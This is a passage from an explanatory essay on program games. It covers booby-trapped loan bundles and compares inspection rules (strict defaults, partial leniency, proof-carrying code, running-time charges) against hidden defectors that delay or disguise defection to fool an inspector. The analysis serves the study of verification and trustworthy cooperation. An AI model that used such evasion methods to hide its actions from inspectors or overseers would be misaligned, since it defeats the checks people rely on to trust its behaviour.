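If the seller distributes the loans at random, each product gets a similar share of lemons and buyers lose little. But the seller can concentrate the lemons in a few products, and a small share is enough to make a product fail. Suppose a product contains 10,000 loans. With no lemons, it has about 5,000 defaults, with a standard deviation of 50. If the threshold for failure is 5,150 defaults, the product fails about once in 700 times. Replacing 6% of the loans with lemons raises the expected number of defaults to 5,300, and the product then fails about 99.9% of the time.

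Arora and colleagues call such a group of products a booby trap. They assume that the composition of every product is public. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of 2n classes to see whether it appears too often in some group of products. Random mixing almost never produces such a pattern, so finding one would reveal the tampering. But with 1,000 classes and 100 possible lemons, there are more than 10¹³⁹ sets to check.

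The next table shows how much value buyers can lose because of the lemons, for 10,000 classes and 1,000 products with 2,500 loans each. The numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only the rough scale.

| What the seller offers | Loans mixed at random | Booby trap |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Products that pay in full or not at all | n·N/(M√D), or 0.2n | n√(N/M), or 3.2n |
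| Products whose payment falls gradually after the threshold | n·N/(MD), or 0.004n | n√(N/(MD)), or 0.06n |
| An all-or-nothing product built from all-or-nothing products | Close to 0 | N/4, the whole payment |

Honest bundling protects buyers from the seller's private knowledge. With all-or-nothing products, however, buyers lose more to a trap than they would by buying the loans directly. Gradual payments limit the losses, but buyers still lose about 16 times as much to a trap as to random mixing.

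These results depend on an unproved assumption about graphs. In a graph that connects each product to the loan classes it contains, a booby trap is a cluster with unusually many connections. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain cluster sizes, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a graph with a planted cluster from a random one. They chose almost the strongest version consistent with the algorithms known at the time, and they acknowledge that better algorithms would reduce the losses. The results describe what happens as the market grows very large, and they do not show that any real seller planted a trap.

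If the assumption holds, no efficient inspection method can detect the tampering. ANTI(k), by contrast, was written to defeat a search with one particular budget. Unlike most hidden defectors, the loan products are difficult because a buyer cannot run one in advance to see what it pays. The payment depends on defaults that have not happened yet.

Even the outcome may not reveal the trap. In the simplest version of the model, every lemon loan defaults, so buyers can identify the lemon classes afterwards and find the trap. Arora and colleagues also consider a version in which default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Half the good classes then look like lemons even after the default rates are known, so the trap may remain hard to find.

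Honest sellers pay for the buyers' uncertainty. Since buyers cannot rule out a trap, they assume that there is one. Arora and colleagues illustrate the cost with a seller who needs cash and values each dollar of future loan income at 90 cents. A tenth of the seller's loan classes are lemons. The losses below are relative to a sale in which buyers know everything the seller knows, as a percentage of what the loans would be worth without lemons:

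| How the seller sells | Seller's loss |
|---|---|
| One well-designed product | 1% |
| Many products, buyers with unlimited computing power | 2.34% |
| The loans themselves | 6.23% |
| Many products, buyers with realistic computing power | 8.54% |
| No sale | 9% |

Complexity removes almost all the benefit of selling, much as a strict default removes an honest complex program's benefit from cooperating. The calculation assumes that the seller keeps the same fraction of every product. Arora and colleagues believe this is the best strategy but have not proved it.

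Computer scientists know of no simple way for an honest seller to prove that the products contain no trap. Someone who knows where a trap is can prove it exists by pointing to the products and classes involved, because anyone can then count the connections. But to show that no trap exists, the seller would have to rule out every possible cluster.

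## Which rules make hiding unprofitable without shutting out honest programs?

An inspector that cannot tell hidden defectors from honest complex programs can still influence what each earns. A good rule keeps the hidden defector's payoff at or below 3, the payoff its author could get by submitting an easy-to-analyze program that cooperates. It also keeps the honest complex program's payoff as far as possible above 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

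### Defecting on everything unreadable

A strict default removes any gain from hiding, because a hidden defector earns 1 against DUPOC, the same as a program that defects openly. But an honest program that is too complex for the inspector to read also earns 1, instead of the 3 it would earn if the inspector could read it.

Critch and colleagues argue that this loss is useful because it gives authors a reason to write legible code. They add that DUPOC cooperates with a broad class of programs, roughly those that always cooperate with legible cooperators. A population containing DUPOCs therefore rewards both legibility and programs that reward legibility.

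Strict inspectors built on different methods can still analyze each other well enough to cooperate. Oesterheld proves that any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded fair bot cooperate, provided that ε is small enough for PrudentBot's test. For example, the fair bot cooperates whenever DUPOC does, and DUPOC cooperates if it can prove that the fair bot will. So if there is a proof that the fair bot cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. These results mostly ignore limits on proof length.

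A strict inspector can also accept a weaker proof. Critch and colleagues define a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. At q = 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time. An opponent can exploit this tolerance by defecting in a tenth of games, but if the two programs draw their random numbers independently, each still gets an average payoff of 2.89. The weaker requirement helps honest programs with a small unpredictable component, though their programmers still need to prove how small it is.

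Critch and colleagues pose the open problem of whether a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every program rewards legible cooperation. Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues suggest that it might not. Every population reached full cooperation, but most still contained TitForTatBot, which defects on DBot and EBot even though both cooperate with it. DBot and EBot had died out by then, so this no longer put TitForTatBot at a disadvantage. None of the eight programs represented an author deciding whether to untangle complicated code, so the simulations provide little evidence about that choice.

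Suppose a share s of inspectors are strict, the rest are fully lenient, and rewriting a program legibly loses its author L per game. Before subtracting L, rewriting raises the payoff from 1 to 3 against strict inspectors and leaves it unchanged against lenient ones, so authors gain by rewriting if L is less than 2s. That limit is 2 if every inspector is strict and 0.2 if only a tenth are. Inspectors may not be strict enough to make rewriting worthwhile, because each gains by being lenient while hidden defectors make up less than two thirds of the unreadable programs. Strictness also doesn't help authors whose programs have to be complex.

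### Cooperating just under half the time

With the usual payoffs, an inspector can cooperate after just under half of its inconclusive inspections without making hiding profitable. An honest complex program that always cooperates then gets an average payoff of almost 1.5. The inspector defects in just over half of their games, so it averages about 4.

The honest program does better if both programs see the same random number. Suppose the game reveals a number between 0 and 1 after the authors submit their code. The inspector first looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates whatever the number is. If it finds neither that proof nor a proof of defection, it cooperates when the number is below g and defects otherwise. An honest complex program can also cooperate only when the number is below g, so the two programs either both cooperate or both defect. Each averages gR + (1 − g)P, or 1 +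 2g, which is almost 2 when g is just under 1/2. A hidden defector still averages 1 + 4g, which is almost 3 for the same g.

The words "whatever the number is" are essential because, without them, an author could write a program that averages about 4 by cooperating legibly when the number requires strictness and hiding its defection when the number requires leniency.

| Temptation T | Largest safe g | Honest program, private number | Honest program, shared number |
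|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

If T is above 7 and the inspector keeps its number private, honest complex programs earn less by cooperating than they would under mutual defection. Sharing the number prevents this, but these programs still earn less than hidden defectors, so authors who can only write unreadable code have no reason to be honest.

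### Asking the author for a proof

Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, so an inspector could leave the search to the opponent's author. Computer scientists developed this idea to protect operating systems, which sometimes run code from an untrusted application in their core, the kernel. A faulty or malicious program there could damage everything else. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a method in which whoever writes such code attaches a formal proof that it is safe.

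The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory locations that outside code may read. A fixed procedure turns the policy and the submitted code into a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy. The programmer proves the statement and sends the proof with the code. The kernel then derives the statement again from the code it received and checks the proof against it, so a valid proof about some other program fails. If someone alters the code and the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

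Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. The kernel had to check each program's proof only once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The filters were written in hand-tuned assembly language, which is hard for people to read. Necula reports that they ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard interpreted language. A program's code therefore doesn't have to be simple for an inspector to check it.

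In a program game, the proof has to concern the opponent's response to the inspector. Under CIMCIC's condition, the opponent's author has to prove only that if the inspector cooperates with the program, the program cooperates with the inspector. This avoids the apparent circularity of requiring proof of cooperation from a program that cooperates only if the inspector does. The proof is easy for a program that runs the inspector and copies its action, and the run is short because the inspector only checks a proof.

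The condition is also safe. If the inspector cooperated with a program that defects, the statement it had proved would be false, which cannot happen if the proof system is sound. An inspector that defects unless it finds such a proof therefore limits every hidden defector to a payoff of 1, no matter how the defector's author wrote the code.

The honest author has to do the work of producing the proof. The proof raises the author's payoff by 2 points per game compared with a strict default, so an author who counts the work as a loss of 1,000 points breaks even after 500 games against the same inspector. A different inspector may require a new proof. Duclaux and colleagues spent about two months on their Lean proofs, but much of that work went into general results that later authors could reuse, so two months overstates the time needed for a single proof.

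For some honest programs, a proof may be too hard to produce. Necula and Lee generated the proofs for their filters automatically, but those filters contained no loops, and they say that proof generation cannot be fully automated in general. Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe would work for software of realistic size. He thought it more promising for the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, to produce the proof as it translates. That would help people who write in a suitable language from the start, but not the owner of a neural network whose decision to cooperate depends on millions of learned numbers, because perhaps nobody knows why the network cooperates.

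Programs that cooperate only if a search fails are also difficult, because a proof that the search fails may exceed the search's own budget. Supplied proofs ease this problem, since an inspector can check a proof of a billion characters but could never search for one. The inspector still has to limit the proof's length, or an opponent could use up its time with an endless file.

### Keeping the complex part away from the action

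Authors can also change the program to make the proof easier. Necula gives the example of a program that looks up entries in a table. Proving that it never looks beyond the end of the table may be hard, but if the author adds a check before each lookup, the proof needs to cover only the check. An honest complex program can use a similar design, with a short outer program that chooses the action:

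```
OUTER(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    run the complex part for up to s steps and save its results
    choose the action by DUPOC(k)'s rule
```

An inspector has to prove only that the complex part stops after s steps, that it cannot change the line below it, and that this line ignores the saved results. The inspector does not have to understand the complex part. Without the step limit, the inspector would also have to prove that the complex part halts.

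In the prisoner's dilemma, an honest program loses almost nothing by using this design. The game has only two actions, and an honest program is meant to cooperate whenever its opponent does. If the complex part does other work, such as planning how to use the disk space in Tennenholtz's example, a simple rule can make the choice just as well. A hidden defector gains nothing from the design. If its readable outer program cooperates and the complex part can't override that choice, it has to cooperate, and if the complex part can override it, a strict inspector defects.

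The design has a bigger drawback when the author wanted the complex part to influence the choice. PrudentBot, for instance, uses its additional search to identify and exploit unconditional cooperators. Replacing that search with DUPOC's rule makes the program easier to verify but lowers its payoff against each unconditional cooperator from 5 to 3.

Games with many ways to cooperate are even harder. Suppose two firms can cooperate in ten ways, but only one suits the circumstances, and only a complex program can work out which. The right way gives each firm a payoff of 3, and any other gives each 1. If the outer program fixes one way in advance, and each is equally likely to be right, each firm averages 1.2, which is barely better than mutual defection.

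The outer program can avoid most of this loss by letting the complex part choose from a published list of harmless actions and blocking everything else. The inspector then has to verify only the list and the block, and the firms get 3. This works when the action itself shows whether it is harmful. It fails for the loan products in the last section, because no efficient method is thought to exist for telling a harmless bundle from a booby trap.

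Adding even one action to the game can cause difficulties. Critch and colleagues describe a game with a third option, encroachment, which is more tempting than defection and more harmful to the other player. They want a program that tries for mutual cooperation, falls back on mutual defection if it cannot prove mutual cooperation, and encroaches only as a last resort. Writing such a program with limited proof searches is an open problem, because the second choice depends on the first search having failed.

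### Limiting and charging for running time

If the rules limit how long programs may run, an inspector with more time than its opponent can simulate that opponent to the end and never needs a default. Honest complex programs that finish in time then get 3, and delaying defectors get 1. But when both players face the same limit, neither inspector has the extra time. An honest program that runs even slightly over a fixed limit also fails completely, as when it needs 61 minutes and the limit is one hour.

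Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, replaces the limit with a gradual reduction in payoff. Each player submits a program that reads both programs' code and may run for any length of time. If the program takes t steps, its player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the technology of the time. A player whose program never halts gets 0, and an opponent whose program does halt gets the best payoff its action could have earned, reduced for its own running time. Each program's running time reduces only its own player's payoff, because Fortnow did not want to punish one player for the other's slow program.

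In his equilibrium, each program first checks whether the other has the expected text. If it does, both carry out the agreed plan. If not, the program simulates the other without a time limit and then takes the action that hurts it most. A defector cannot outlast this simulation. If the defector returns "defect" after t steps, the simulator defects too, and the defector gets δᵗ, which is less than 1. If the defector tries to simulate the simulator, neither program halts and both players get 0.

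Fortnow uses this to prove a general theorem about games in which payoffs are zero or more and each player can do better than the worst payoff the other could force on it. Any outcome, or random mixture of outcomes, that gives both players at least that worst payoff can be approximated in equilibrium. For every margin ε, some δ below 1 allows an equilibrium whose payoffs are within ε of the target payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can get almost 3.

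For random mixtures, each program carries a random string of binary digits, and the two programs combine their strings digit by digit. If either player chose a string at random, the combination is random, whatever the other player chose. The same method could supply the shared number for partial leniency without a referee, provided that neither player sees the other's string before submitting.

But Fortnow's equilibrium shuts out honest complex programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection always hurts an opponent most, so an honest program with unexpected text gets 0 for cooperating, even if the simulation has just shown that it cooperates. The time penalty deters delay, but the equilibrium still depends on recognizing a particular text.

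A natural repair is to copy the simulated action instead of always punishing. An honest program that cooperates after t steps then gets 3δᵗ, and a defector still gets less than 1. This is no longer an exact equilibrium, because a player could save time by cooperating immediately without checking the other program. But if the check takes 1,000 steps, skipping it gains only about three billionths of a point. A more serious problem is that two copying programs with different texts would simulate each other forever and both get 0. The repair works only for honest programs that can recognize the copying rule without simulating it.

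With δ at 1 − 10⁻¹², honest programs pay very little unless they run for a long time:

| Steps the program takes | Time at a billion steps per second | Honest program's payoff | Delaying defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 second | 2.997 | 0.999 |
| 100 billion | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.71 | 0.90 |
| 1 trillion | 17 minutes | 1.10 | 0.37 |

Beyond about 1.1 trillion steps, the honest program would do better if both programs defected immediately. Fortnow similarly argues that chess players should search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, because searching every possible continuation would reduce the value of winning below the small payoff for resigning at once. That may be sensible in chess, but the penalty for computation applies equally to useful work and an idle loop.

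The charge also depends on where the payoff scale puts zero. Subtracting 4 from every payoff leaves the same dilemma, but mutual cooperation is now worth −1, so a player would rather run forever and get 0. Fortnow's condition that payoffs cannot be negative rules this out. Adding 100 to every payoff makes the charge much heavier relative to what is at stake, so an honest program does worse than immediate mutual defection once it runs for about 20 billion steps, instead of 1.1 trillion. Whoever sets the rules therefore has to choose both the zero point and δ carefully.

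### Reducing leniency for longer or slower programs

An inspector might instead be less lenient the further a program exceeds some normal length or running time. This seems fair, but the author of a hidden defector will exceed the limit by whatever amount gets the most leniency.

Suppose the leniency rate is just under 1/2 for programs that barely exceed the inspector's simulation budget, and halves each time the running time doubles. DELAY(s) needs only one step more than the budget, so it earns almost 3. An honest program that needs eight times the budget gets a rate of about 1/16 and earns about 1.13, even with a shared random number. The penalty falls almost entirely on the honest program, which would have earned almost 2 if the rate had stayed just under 1/2 for every program.

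Running time is also difficult to use as evidence. An inspector that stopped a simulation early does not know how much longer the opponent would have run. If the simulation had finished, the inspector would know the opponent's action and need no default. Programmers could declare a maximum running time, enforced under the rules, but a defector's programmer can declare the same limit as an honest one.

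Code length is visible immediately but often misleading. DELAY(s) and ANTI(k) are short, while an honest neural network may fill gigabytes. A defector's author can add unused code to match any length that inspectors favour, and an idle loop to match any longer running time. By the theorem on undetectable deviations, an inspector that measures only length or only running time therefore cannot sustain cooperation in a pure equilibrium. Defecting programs of the same length are plentiful, since an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰⁰ texts of length 100.

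Combining the two measurements does not solve the problem. Someone writing a defector can take an honest program and change only the line that returns its action. The result has almost exactly the same length and running time as the original, and it may do the same useful work.

A penalty can still help if it costs defectors more than honest programs. Let m be what it costs a hidden defector per game, and h what it costs an honest complex program. The safe leniency rate rises to (2 + m)/4, up to a maximum of 1 at m = 2. With a shared random number, the honest program then averages

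1 + 2g − h = 2 + m/2 − h.

The honest program benefits only if its penalty, h, is less than half of m. If both programs face the same penalty, every increase in it leaves the honest program worse off, even though the inspector becomes more lenient. At m = h = 2, the inspector can be fully lenient, but the honest program gets 3 − 2 = 1, the same as under a strict default.

The costs might differ in this way if honest programs produce something valuable while they run and defectors only waste time. But the difference disappears if a defector borrows an honest program's work. Honest programs might also all finish within a known time that hidden defectors have to exceed. The inspector could then simulate every opponent for that long and defect on any still running, so it wouldn't need graded leniency.

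### The six rules compared

The table assumes that hiding is free and succeeds unless the rule prevents it. The honest complex program reciprocates when it can predict the inspector's action and cooperates otherwise. "Almost" means the leniency rate is just under 1/2.

| Rule | Legible cooperator | Honest complex program | Hidden defector | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict default | 3 | 1 | 1 | The author cannot make the complex program legible |
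| Partial leniency | 3 | Almost 1.5 with a private number, almost 2 with a shared one | Almost 3 | Authors cannot predict the random number |
| Proof supplied with the code, strict default without one | 3 | 3 minus the cost of the proof, or 1 without a proof | 1 | The proof system is sound, and legible cooperators can supply a proof at no cost |
| Readable outer program, strict default otherwise | 3 | 3 if a simple rule can choose the action, 1.2 in the example with ten forms of cooperation | 1 | The complex part cannot override the outer program |
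| Charge for running time, with an inspector that simulates and copies | Almost 3 | 2.997 after a billion steps, 1.10 after a trillion | Less than 1 | δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², and opponents are deterministic and do not simulate the inspector |
| Leniency that falls with running time | 3 | About 1.13 at eight times the budget | Almost 3 | The programs share a random number, and leniency starts just under 1/2 and halves with each doubling |
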